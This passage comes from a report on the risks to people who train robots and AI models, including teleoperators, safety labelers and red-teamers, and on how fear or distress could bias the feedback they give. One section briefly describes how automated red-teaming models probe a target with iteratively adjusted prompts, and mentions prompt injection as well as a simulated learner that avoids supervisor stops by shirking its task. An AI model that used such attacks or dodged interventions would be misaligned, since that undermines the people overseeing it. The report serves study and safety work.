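| Fixed blur | Weak: no benefit in a randomised experiment | Large loss of accuracy if the blur is strong |
| Blur that people can lift | Limited: less expected exhaustion with hover in one small experiment | No significant loss of accuracy or speed |
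| Milder wording | Limited: no gain in mood or fatigue in one small experiment | Hides wording that labelers may need to judge |
| Warnings | Interviews and recommendations | May deter workers or influence their answers |
| Exposure caps and rotation | Recommendations, with conflicting surveys on hours | More staff to train, and more people exposed |
| Hourly pay and penalty-free skipping | Recommendations | Paid time without labels, and harder material for those who don't skip |
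| Support from colleagues | Surveys link it to lower distress | Paid time |
| Counselling | Survey found no link between use and lower distress | Paid time, and workers' fears about privacy |
| Resilience training | Stable scores in a before-and-after study | Paid time |
| Imagining protective glass | Randomised experiment found no effect on mood, anxiety or number of intrusive memories | False sense of safety |
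| Tetris after exposure | Suggested for visual flashbacks | A few minutes, and little help with guilt |
| De-roling and debriefing | Borrowed from acting | Time after each session |

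## Replacing exposed people with simulation, remote control or AI

The most complete protection is to remove the person from the hazard, since slowing a robot arm or blurring an image still leaves them exposed to it. A robot can practise in software, its teacher can work from another building, and an AI model can read abusive text in place of a labeler. Developers already do all three. The main questions are what the system loses when the person leaves and what happens to the people who remain.

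### Practising in simulation first

A robot trained in simulation can make dangerous mistakes, such as swinging its arm at someone's head, without hurting anybody. Engineers build a software copy of the robot and its surroundings, where the robot's policy (the learned rule that chooses its actions) improves by trial and error. Rudin (2026) points out in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* that engineers can reset a simulation instantly and run many copies at once, whereas millions of attempts on a real robot would take years and destroy the hardware. Rudin has a commercial interest because he runs a company that trains robots this way, but these advantages are hard to dispute.

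The copy is never exact. Real surfaces are stickier and real cameras noisier than simulated ones, so a policy that works in software may fail on the machine. Engineers then have to tune it on the real robot, and people can come back within its reach. *GeCo-SRT* (2026) describes one way to do this:

1. Engineers train a base policy in simulation.
2. The real robot follows it while an operator watches.
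3. When the operator expects a failure, they take over by teleoperation, and the software records which actions were theirs.
4. Engineers combine these records with data from the simulation.
5. They use the combined data to train an add-on that adjusts how the robot interprets its 3D sensor data, leaving the base policy unchanged.

The real-world stage can be short. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) needed only about 50 human corrections to train an add-on for tasks that involve pressing and sliding against objects. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) used less than five minutes of recorded real remote operation to build a simulated operator, then trained an assistant in simulation to make fine adjustments to a real operator's commands. *SPARR* (2026) uses trial and error in the real-world stage too, with the robot tuning its assembly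 skills on its own attempts and adding its faster successes to the examples it learns from. Nobody has to push the arm, but people still need to stay clear of it while it explores.

Some feedback can't come from a simulation. Software can detect whether a peg went into a hole, but only the person wearing an exoskeleton can report that a new gait is frightening.

### What human corrections add

*AutoIntervene* (2026) compares several ways of improving a robot's policy on seven tasks. The researchers trained an initial policy further on either additional full demonstrations or short takeovers from moments when the robot was failing. After two rounds, the policies trained on takeovers succeeded more often on average than the initial policy or the one trained on extra demonstrations. The best version, which hands control back once the robot has returned to a situation covered by its demonstrations,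 raised average success by 49.1 percentage points.

That version also used about 74 per cent less recorded control time than the extra demonstrations, or about 16 minutes for each hour of demonstrating. That figure doesn't seem to include the time the operator still has to spend watching the robot between takeovers.

The comparison shows that a little human help when a robot is failing can be more useful than a lot of help at other times. Because the alternative to takeovers was more human demonstrations, it doesn't show that people are indispensable. A fairer test of whether to remove people would give another group of robots the same extra time in simulation.

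Corrections also do not always improve on what the robot would have done. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated the value of each action in their simulated tasks and found that the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. They therefore recommend treating corrections as soft guidance.

### Remote control at close range

Teleoperation lets people keep correcting the robot and, in principle, prevents it from colliding with them, but many operators stand next to the robot. Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026) describes Chen Wenhai, a 23-year-old trainer in Hubei province, who wears a headset and a motion-capture suit while a humanoid about his height copies his movements beside him as they make coffee.

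China has turned this kind of work into an industry. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026) reports that more than 40 state-funded training centres appeared in about a year, about two dozen of them fully operational. The largest is in Beijing. Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) lists 16 full-scale practice settings there, including factory work and care for elderly people. In *Do Androids Dream of Domestic Feats?*, Hou (2026) counts nearly 200 human teachers and 100 humanoids at the centre, and the robots move near teachers who wear headsets.

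A falling humanoid could hit a trainer that close, and a headset that shows the robot's view may keep the trainer from seeing it topple. Limits on contact force matter as much for this trainer as for someone who teaches by touch.

American operators can work just as close to the robots. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* profiles Fernando Flores of the San Francisco startup Encord, who can spend eight hours a day making a pair of nearby robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. After each attempt, he empties the mug back into the pot by hand, so he has to reach into or near the arms' workspace hundreds of times unless he moves the mug away first.

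Tutor Intelligence, a US robotics company, has 100 robots in Watertown, Massachusetts, and operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. The distance protects most of the operators from being hit by a robot arm, but it doesn't necessarily protect people on site, who presumably still have to pick up dropped parts and repair the machines. Maintenance featured in more than half of the US robot deaths that Layne studied.

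Some companies collect training data by recording people doing tasks with no robot present. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* describes workers who wear sensors while they fold clothes or tighten screws, for about 20 yuan an hour. Zhou, a reporter for the news site Rest of World, describes a woman in Shandong province who films herself doing chores for six hours a day. This removes the danger from the robot, but it is not interactive training, because nobody responds to what a robot does. A researcher told Zhou that training robots for arbitrary environments on such videos, or on teleoperation data, was "very unproven".

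Controlling a robot remotely can also make the data worse. Rudin argues that operators can't feel what they are touching or judge depth well, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same. *ViewVR* (2025) provides some independent support, as the lack of touch feedback was a particular problem when people had to remove a connector.

Better equipment can recover some of what is lost with remote control. Participants in *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026) strongly agreed that vibrating controllers helped them avoid collisions. *PUPPET* (2026) found that people who controlled a laboratory robot through a headset produced usable recordings far more often than people who used a flat screen. The headset users also reported a lower workload and were about as confident as people who operated the robot in person.

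### Headset sickness, strain and fatigue

Studies of headset sickness have produced conflicting results. In the trial with vibrating controllers, 95 per cent of participants reported no nausea, dizziness or fatigue, and one person had minor eye strain. If that person made up the other 5 per cent, the trial had about 20 participants. The researchers concluded that the system was suitable for extended use, but people who felt fine after the experiment may still feel ill after a full shift.

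*The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) reports that sickness scores came close to a level of concern when people controlled a real robot, but were minimal in simulated trials, where people spent less time. The researchers thought that less video delay and a sharper picture would help. The delay and the longer sessions could each explain the higher scores with the real robot, so a trial that varied only session length would be valuable. Some operators in the *ViewVR* experiments also had motion sickness.

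Evidence on strain is limited to a few remarks. Flores said the repetition "can cause some discomfort". eWeek's *China Opens 'Robot Schools' to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* quotes a project leader saying that trainers may repeat one action tens of thousands of times. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that a centre with 40 trainers produces more than 20,000 pieces of usable data a day. That is over 500 per trainer, or about one action a minute in an eight-hour shift if each piece is one recorded action. China Daily (2026) describes a planned centre in Fujian province that will run around the clock, which could add night work.

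No centre appears to have published rates of injury, sickness or fatigue among its trainers. The Wuhan trainers are on average just over 20 years old, and repetitive strain can take years to develop, so a lack of complaints now would not be reassuring. Overexertion caused about a fifth of the robot-related compensation claims in Ohio. Rotating trainers between tasks and limiting their time in headsets would be sensible even before better data arrive.

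### How an AI model rates harmful text

For language models, the equivalent of distance is to have another model read the output. Anthropic introduced an influential version in 2022, called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticised its own answers against a short list of written principles and AI feedback replaced many human judgements of harm. Later systems use much longer rules. The process usually works like this:

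1. People write rules for a category such as harassment, with exceptions and examples.
2. The model in training produces one or more replies.
3. A second model reads the rules and the conversation, then decides whether a reply breaks the rules or which of two replies follows them better.
4. Developers train on these decisions as they would on people's preference labels.
5. People check a sample, along with cases on which several AI raters disagree, and rewrite any rules that turn out to be unclear.

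*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a test at the technology company Cisco in which three people and three leading AI models applied the same rules to 392 conversations. The rules for harassment alone run to more than 300 lines. The people did not all agree on whether someone was seeking to commit a non-violent crime in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 4.3% for the people and 3.8% for the models.

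Berlin and Swanda found two common human errors. People often rejected a category because another one seemed to fit better, although both could apply. They also flagged alarming phrases, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the exceptions. It is hard for a person to keep 300 lines of rules in mind, but a model can reread them every time.

However, three models can agree and all be wrong, so it also matters how often they agree with people. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

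κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9 per cent of the time (κ = 0.76). A κ (kappa) of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found, on 80 samples, that AI judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. On tests like these, an AI judge can replace a human rater with little loss of agreement.

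Agreement is lower in some other settings. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared an AI judge with 18 bilingual annotators on South Asian languages and found an average kappa of 0.64. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people who spoke the relevant language judged each item. Individual judgements matched the AI-generated label 88.1 per cent of the time for simple queries but only 72.6 per cent for model replies, which developers need to rate in training. Some of that gap comes from people disagreeing with each other.

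A good average can hide a serious weakness. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports 72.2 per cent agreement between an AI judge and a person on safety risk, but the judge matched none of the 11 labels that marked a risk. Always answering "no risk" would have scored 79.6 per cent. Chance agreement was high because most items were harmless, and kappa was only 0.14:

(0.722 − 0.677) / (1 − 0.677) ≈ 0.14

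*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that automated labels matched a person's in 35 of 38 cases in which the model had complied with a request, but in only 5 of 27 that the person classed as safe help. Training on such labels could teach a model to mistake safe help for something else. Both results depend on one person's labels, though, and that person could have been wrong where the labels disagreed.

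AI raters don't remove the need for judgement either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI raters gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 per cent of items in a widely used safety dataset, so the choice of rater can change thousands of labels without anyone noticing.

### How automated red-teaming works

An automated red-teaming system provokes bad output in place of human testers. Developers specify which kinds of harm to look for. The attacking model then repeatedly sends the target model a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts the prompt, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) explains. It drops attempts that fail and builds on those that work. Developers can then train the target to resist the successful attacks.

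*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates its automated system by how many attacks it finds, how many of six threat categories it covers, and how much the attacks differ from known ones. Experts audit a sample to estimate how many reported failures are false alarms, so a few people still read the results.

OpenAI reported that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 per cent of cases on one benchmark, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers, according to Alice's *What OpenAI's GPT-Red Means for Every AI Vendor*. OpenAI still needs people to test attacks that use images or unfold over several turns, according to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*.

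The benchmark covered prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. Testing for this is important for security, but it doesn't usually require people to write about child abuse. The red-teamers most at risk play a predator or a suicidal teenager, often over several turns, and that is one of the areas where OpenAI still uses people. The 84 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much distress automation prevents, though it is impressive evidence of what automation can find.

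An automated attacker can also miss any harm that developers left off its list. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that most lists reflect English-speaking countries. He translated standard test prompts into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and tried them on a small Llama model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts but 35 (9.3 per cent) to 375 prompts in the other languages. Another AI model judged the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones, so some of the 35 may be errors.

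Gaikwad concludes that testers need different backgrounds from the developers. His experiment supports only part of this, because a person had to think of testing other languages but software did the rest on a home computer in about two hours. That suggests a useful division of labour, in which people identify missing kinds of harm and software searches for examples. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) similarly reports that recent research favours combining manual and automated testing, because manual testing is slow, costly and inconsistent.

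### Who is left with the hardest items

Automation can reduce a team's total exposure while making the work worse for those who remain. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 items a day, spending three minutes on each. Ninety are mild and score 1 point each for severity, and ten are severe and score 6 points each. The day's exposure is (90 × 1) + (10 × 6) = 150 points over five hours, or 30 points an hour.

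Now suppose AI handles the 90 mild items and passes on the ten severe ones. Exposure falls to 60 points, but the work takes only half an hour, so exposure per hour is now 120 points. The effect on each person depends on staffing. The table shows a team of ten who each had 100 items a day.

| Arrangement | Total for the team | Exposure per reviewer | Reviewing time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1,500 points | 150 points | 5 hours |
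| AI takes 90%, all ten reviewers stay | 600 points | 60 points | 30 minutes |
| AI takes 90%, one reviewer stays | 600 points | 600 points | 5 hours |

In the last row, nine people are no longer exposed, while the tenth sees four times as much as before. The points are arbitrary, and nobody knows whether one severe item does as much harm as six mild ones. But the example shows why a company can't prove its reviewers are safer by reporting how many items AI handles.

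The items an AI finds hardest are not always the most disturbing. Most of the disagreements that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand were ambiguous cases, and slurs in educational text were a common type. If the ten remaining items were ambiguous but mild, exposure would fall to 10 points in half an hour, and the hourly rate would also fall, to 20 points. Exposure therefore depends on whether the company sends people the unclear cases or the severe ones.

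Meta (2026) said that AI would take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content" while people made the most complex decisions. It also told the Irish Examiner that people would always help review the most severe areas that involve reports to law enforcement, such as child safety and suicide. Giving repetitive graphic reviews to AI should reduce the severity of what reviewers see per hour, but keeping people on the most severe areas could increase it.

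AI is already replacing human content moderators on a large scale. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) lists a June headline that AI had replaced half of Meta's human reviews, and the Irish Examiner cites a plan to replace about 90 per cent by the end of 2026. Kastrenakes reported in The Verge that TikTok began removing some videos automatically in the United States and Canada partly to limit how many distressing ones its moderators had to watch. Gatchalian's *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users* (2025) reports that by 2025 TikTok's systems were removing 85 per cent of 1.6 million flagged videos a day, which would leave about 240,000 a day.

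Neither company appears to have published how severe the remaining material is or how many hours each person spends on it. Outsiders have trouble getting basic information. MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025) reports that TikTok did not give British MPs its data or risk assessment when they asked how job cuts would affect users' safety. To show whether automation reduces reviewers' exposure, a company would need to record each reviewer's hours and the severity of what they saw, before and after introducing it.

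### Sparing people the work, or shutting them out

There is a good case that nobody should read descriptions of child abuse all day if software can do it well enough. Clear violations are the best place to start, because AI raters handle them well and people gain little by seeing them. The benefit is less clear for workers who also lose their income, as many of Covalen's annotators stood to do.

The argument for keeping people is based on what they notice. Gaikwad cites earlier research in which red-teamers caught the kinds of failure their backgrounds had prepared them to expect. The former Covalen annotator who spoke to the Irish Examiner said she couldn't imagine a machine doing the work by itself. She had a personal stake in the job, but she had also done it for 14 months. Some people want the role, including most of the South Koreans who had red-teamed a chatbot for prejudice against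 their own universities.

Excluding people for their own protection can harm the group they belong to. Gaikwad describes how, from 1977 to 1993, the US drug regulator kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. The rule was meant to protect them, but it left doctors with dosing and side-effect data that came mostly from men. If developers kept everyone who had faced a prejudice from testing a model for it, the model could end up safe mainly for people who had not faced it.

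A reasonable compromise is to let people with relevant experience define the harm, have software generate and read most of the tests, and have those people check a small sample. This should cut their hours, though nobody seems to have measured its effect on their well-being. Even writing the rules involves some exposure. Berlin and Swanda left their rules unpublished because the documents contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour and examples that others could misuse.

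## How risk to the teacher could bias what a system learns

People who keep training a system may give different feedback because the work frightens or distresses them. Learning algorithms usually treat each choice, push or stop as a judgement about the task, so a robot or chatbot could learn the wrong lesson from someone who was only protecting themselves. The four effects described here are predictions based on how the algorithms work, and the numbers are invented to show how large the effects could be.

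### The preference model

Most systems that learn from preference labels use the same formula. It assumes that the person has a reward in mind for each option, meaning a number for how good that option is, and that better options are more likely to win:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person prefers A to B, r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of β times the difference in reward. β (beta), often called the rationality coefficient, measures how closely choices follow rewards. If β is 0, the person chooses each option half the time, whatever the rewards. If β is 2 and A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 88 per cent of the time.

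Developers infer the rewards from people's choices, usually with one fixed value of β for everybody. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard model also assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. The model has no term for how the person feels or whether they are in danger.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the formula to many other kinds of feedback. Someone who switches a robot off has in effect chosen a motion in which it stays where it is over one in which it carries on. The robot can then infer that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward.

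### Inferring a goal from a push

A push contains more detail than a choice between two options. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the example of an arm carrying a mug of coffee to a table. They model what the person wants at each moment as:

reward = θ·φ − λ‖u‖²

φ is a list of features, such as the mug's tilt or its closeness to the table, each scaled from 0 to 1. θ is a list of weights for how much each feature matters, and θ·φ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. u is the force the person applies, ‖u‖² is the square of its size, and λ sets how much the person dislikes the effort. The person knows θ and the robot has to estimate it:

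1. The robot plans the best path according to its current estimate of θ.
2. When the person pushes, the software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It treats the bent path as the one the person wanted.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths.
4. It changes the weights using θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ_wanted − Φ_planned), where Φ is the list of feature totals for a path and α sets the size of the change.

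Suppose closeness to the table totals 3 on the planned path and 5 on the bent one. With α at 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2, so the arm carries the mug lower for the rest of the task.

The bend is proportional to the force, so a person who pushes half as hard because they are nervous of the arm teaches it roughly half as much. The effort term does not correct for this because it drops out of the calculation before the final step.

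A frightened person may also push the robot to protect themselves rather than to teach it. If they shove the arm away from their face and accidentally tilt the mug, the robot may learn to tilt mugs. Losey and colleagues reduce such unintended learning by assuming that each push is meant to change only one feature and updating only the feature that changed most. This helps with clumsy pushes, but if no feature measures distance from the teacher, the robot still has to attribute the shove to something else.

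Mehta and Losey avoid predefined features by training a neural network to score the person's actual input above slight variations of it. If a teacher cut a correction short out of fear, the network would still learn to score that correction above its variations.

### Skipped items

Selective non-response occurs when whether people give feedback depends on what the feedback would be about. Suppose 20 of 100 chatbot replies are severe, and labelers skip half of those but none of the others. They label 90 replies, of which 10 are severe, so the share of severe replies falls from 20 to about 11 per cent.

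How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. A developer who uses them to estimate how often the chatbot fails badly will get almost half the true figure. A model trained on them to score replies may be affected less, because the 10 labels it does have could all be correct. But it will be less accurate on severe replies, since it was trained on fewer of them.

*Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* describes a standard correction from medical and social research, which weights each answer by the inverse of the response rate. Labelers answered half of the severe items, so each of those labels counts twice (1 / 0.5 = 2). The 10 severe labels then count as 20 and the other 80 count once each, which returns the severe share to 20 per cent.

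The repair works only if the developer knows the response rate, and *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) reports that this rate is hard to estimate when people choose what to rate. The rate can also vary between people and between items. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) found that ten people classifying consumer complaints responded to about 75 to 97 per cent of them, and skipped harder ones more often.

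Weighting also requires the severe items that people label to resemble the ones they skip. Suppose 10 of the 20 severe replies are graphic and people skip exactly those. Weighting still brings the severe share back to 20 per cent, but all of those labels come from the milder half. No weight can fix this, because there are no labels of graphic replies to multiply. Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which means that every kind of item has some chance of being labelled.

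Skipping can do more damage when software chooses which items to send out. In active learning, the software selects the items expected to be most informative, often those whose labels it predicts with the least confidence. If people keep skipping a certain kind of item, those predictions stay uncertain and the software may keep sending similar items. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (2023) shows that this cycle can reinforce itself, and proposes predicting how likely people are to respond before choosing what to send. If people skip items because they are distressing, the cycle would also keep sending them distressing material.

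Developers should therefore record every skip, along with an automatic severity score and, if the person wants to give one, a reason. They could also ask a few willing reviewers to label a small random sample of skipped items in short, well-supported sessions, to find out whether those items differ from the rest. Taking away the right to skip would fill the gap in the data, but it would also expose people to the harm that skipping helps them avoid.

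### Less consistent judgements

Stress might also make people choose less carefully. Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 1, and a labeler's β falls from 2 to 1 during a stressful week. The labeler now picks A 73 per cent of the time instead of 88. A learner that still assumes a β of 2 would infer that A is better by only 0.5.

If this happened equally to every item, it would do little harm. All the differences would be half their true size, but their order would be the same, and developers could compensate by giving the learned reward more weight in training.

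The problem is serious when stress varies between items. Suppose labelers judge politeness on harmless conversations with a β of 2, and safety on disturbing ones with a β of 1. The true advantage of a polite reply over a rude one is 1, and that of a safe reply over a dangerous one is 1.5. A learner that assumes a β of 2 for both will get politeness right but infer only 0.75 for safety. If it adds the two together, it will rank a polite, dangerous reply 0.25 above a rude, safe one, although the safe one is actually better by 0.5. This error occurs even though the labels are unbiased, because they are less reliable on the subject that upset the labelers.

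A developer can't detect the mistake from the labels alone. Only the product of β and the reward difference appears in the formula, so a careful person choosing between similar options looks the same as a tired person choosing between very different ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning choices for which the developer already knows how much better one option is.

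Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, told people what goal to pursue and measured how well their feedback matched it. A small amount of this calibration made the robot's later estimates more accurate. For labelers under stress, developers would have to repeat the calibration under working conditions, since a value measured on a calm first morning may be wrong by the end of the month.

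Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. If a labeler mistakenly picks a reply whose reward is lower by 1, the formula gives that choice a probability of 27 per cent when β is 1, but only 0.7 per cent when β is 5. A learner that assumes a β of 5 will therefore reject the true reward instead of treating the choice as a mistake. When developers are unsure how stressed people are, they should assume a lower β.

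Developers can also vary β from item to item. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate whether each choice reflected a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first impression, and lowered β when it probably did. The trained models preferred biased answers less often, even when biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one. The researchers simulated the biased labels, so the result is not direct evidence about distress, but a developer could lower β in the same way after long or severe exposure.

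Removing inconsistent labelers is riskier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that removing the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If labelers are inconsistent because they took the hardest material, removing their labels also removes much of what the developer knows about that material.

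### Stopping the robot early

Suppose a robot arm is learning to put a glass on a shelf, and a teacher beside it always presses stop when it comes within 30 cm of them. The robot gets no data on what it would have done any closer. Weighting the data can't correct for this, because the chance of observing that part of the motion is zero.

The robot may also draw the wrong conclusion from the stop. Suppose finishing the motion is 2 points better for the task than stopping, but the teacher's fear of being hit counts 3 points against finishing. The teacher then prefers stopping by 1 point overall, so with β at 1 they stop the robot 73 per cent of the time. A learner that leaves out the fear will infer that stopping is 1 point better for the task, although finishing is 2 points better.

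A robot that learns only to avoid being stopped can become useless. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander that the supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and under an earlier method it learned to stay away. The paper's remedy is to start from a policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task, perhaps from demonstrations, and change it only as far as the stops require. An arm trained this way should keep reaching for the shelf, as long as its demonstrations included the last 30 cm.

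A more direct remedy is to model why the person stepped in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, propose a formula that can be written as:

P(step in) = N(g − c)

Here g is how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot, and c is the burden of intervening. N converts g − c into a probability using the bell curve, so that N(0) is 50 per cent. Korkmaz and Bıyık treat c as effort, but for someone who has to grab a moving arm it should also include danger. If g is 1 and c is 0.5, the person steps in 69 per cent of the time. If fear raises c to 2, this falls to 16 per cent.

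The method also learns from inaction, which it treats as a sign that the robot was doing well enough. A teacher who is too scared to touch the arm would then appear to approve of its mistakes. Risk can therefore lead to too few pushes and too many stop-button presses in the same session. Jeon and colleagues suggest that robots could also learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses, but a teacher might press stop instead of pushing only because the button is further from the arm.

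The timing of a correction could help to identify the reason for it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that using timing made it easier to infer, early in a correction, where the person wanted the robot's arm to go. They predicted when people would step in using seven features of the robot's motion, including its progress and how closely it followed the expected path. None of the features measured how close the arm was to the person, so the model could not have identified a stop made out of fear.

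A different risk is that rewarding a robot for takeovers could teach it to get into trouble. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for the actions a person takes during an intervention, so that it will try them more often. In a simple version of this method, credit for the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that made the person step in. The researchers prevent this by calculating the value of later moments without the bonus. This could also mean fewer dangerous moments for a teacher who works within reach of the arm.

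Engineers can separate the reasons for a stop by giving the teacher two buttons, one for "wrong" and one for "too close", that each stop the robot immediately. The software should also record the arm's speed and its distance from the teacher. Engineers can then let the robot finish the same motion behind a barrier or in simulation and ask the teacher to judge the part that the stop cut off.

### Changing thresholds and departing labelers

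Months of exposure could change what a person considers harmful. Suppose replies are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in severity, and a labeler flags the half above 5. They will flag only 40 per cent if they become used to the material and their threshold rises to 6, or 60 per cent if they become more sensitive and it falls to 4. The theory doesn't predict which will happen.

The team's average standard can also change when no individual's does. Suppose five of ten labelers have a threshold of 4 and the other five have a threshold of 6, for an average of 5. If three of the more sensitive labelers, those with a threshold of 4, leave because the work upsets them, the average among the remaining seven rises to 5.4.

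Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how a shift of this kind could spread through training. If strain affects a share *f* of the labels and changes by δ the probability that a rater prefers one kind of reply, the overall probability changes by *f* × δ. With 20 per cent of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47. With β = 1 in the preference model, that is a reward difference of 0.12.

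Later training can magnify this bias. Developers usually reward a chatbot for high-scoring replies and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, a score advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(0.12/p), where p is the strength of the penalty. If p is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. The shift would also be hard to notice, because developers often test the learned reward against other labels from the same people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis whose values have not been measured. They also predict, more specifically, that strained raters will favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. That prediction is plausible but much more speculative than the arithmetic.

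Repeating reference items is the most useful check. Developers can give each person a small set of these items at intervals, reworded enough that people don't just remember their earlier answers. If a person's answers change, their judgement has changed. If each person's answers stay the same but the team's average changes, the cause is probably turnover. Some reference items should be harmless, to show whether distress from one task carries over into another.

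If the same few people always label the worst material at the end of a shift, nobody can tell whether their answers reflect the material, who labelled it or when they labelled it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues for controlling such factors when collecting the data instead of correcting for them later. Developers could randomise when reference items appear without showing anyone more severe material.

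Correcting for people who have left is harder because nobody knows how they would have answered. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness* deals with a similar problem in health research, where researchers must assume how strongly the unseen result affected dropout. A developer could try several assumptions and see whether the conclusions change. Comparing leavers' last reference answers with those of people who stayed would help show which assumptions are reasonable.

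### Fear that the system should learn from

Feedback given out of fear can be useful for training. For example, someone might stop a robot arm because it is swinging a knife towards them. The robot should learn from that correction if the danger will still exist when it is in use, but if the danger exists only during training, the correction distorts what the robot learns.

In the example of the teacher beside the shelf, the better action depends on where the finished robot will work. If it will work next to people who feel as the teacher does, stopping is better by 1 point, and the learner should include the fear. If it will work behind a fence, finishing the motion is better by 2 points. The stops are identical in both cases, so the developer has to tell the learner where the robot will be used.

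The person who trains an exoskeleton is usually the kind of person who will wear it, so their fear of a gait is almost entirely useful evidence of how future wearers would react to it. That is why ROIAL is right to avoid gaits similar to those a wearer has rated badly.

Chatbot labelers' ratings often mix reactions that users would share with reactions to the labeling work itself. A labeler's disgust at a cruel reply is useful because a user would probably feel it too. But a labeler who has read 50 conversations about suicide that day might prefer the shorter of two replies because there is less of it to read, even though a user in crisis may need the longer one.

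A change in a labeler's threshold can also be an improvement. A labeler who flags more replies after six months may have learned to recognize coded insults that newcomers miss. Reference items would show the change but not whether it was for the better, so someone who knows the subject has to review the answers that changed.

Developers can partly measure how risk changes teachers' feedback to a robot arm by asking them to judge the same motions twice, once beside the arm and once from behind a barrier, in random order. If teachers object to a motion only when beside the arm, the objection is probably about their own safety. The barrier must not block their view, or they may miss the mistake.

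## Evidence on whether risk changes the feedback people give

No published experiment appears to have varied how much physical danger people faced while teaching a robot and compared the feedback they gave. Researchers have measured other influences on feedback, such as how often a robot fails and which social group a labeler belongs to. Their results make some of the predicted distortions more plausible than others.

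In the table, "shown" means researchers measured the change in people's feedback. "Suggested" means workers describe the change or researchers measured something closely related. "Untested" means the prediction still depends on theory.

| Predicted distortion | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear makes teachers stop a robot too early | Suggested | People stop robots that look unsafe, but the danger was to the robots |
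| Fear makes teachers push less or miss mistakes | Untested | The main experiment varied the robot's skill, not its danger |
| Distress makes labelers skip items or work less | Suggested | Some raters say it shortened their work |
| Distress makes labels less consistent | Suggested, weakly | Fatigue seems to lower performance, but fatigue is not distress |
| Exposure changes labelers' thresholds | Untested | The size of any change is unknown |
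| Losing certain people changes a team's ratings | Shown for some social groups | Nobody knows how people who leave or fail a screening would have rated |

### How a robot's skill affects its teacher's corrections

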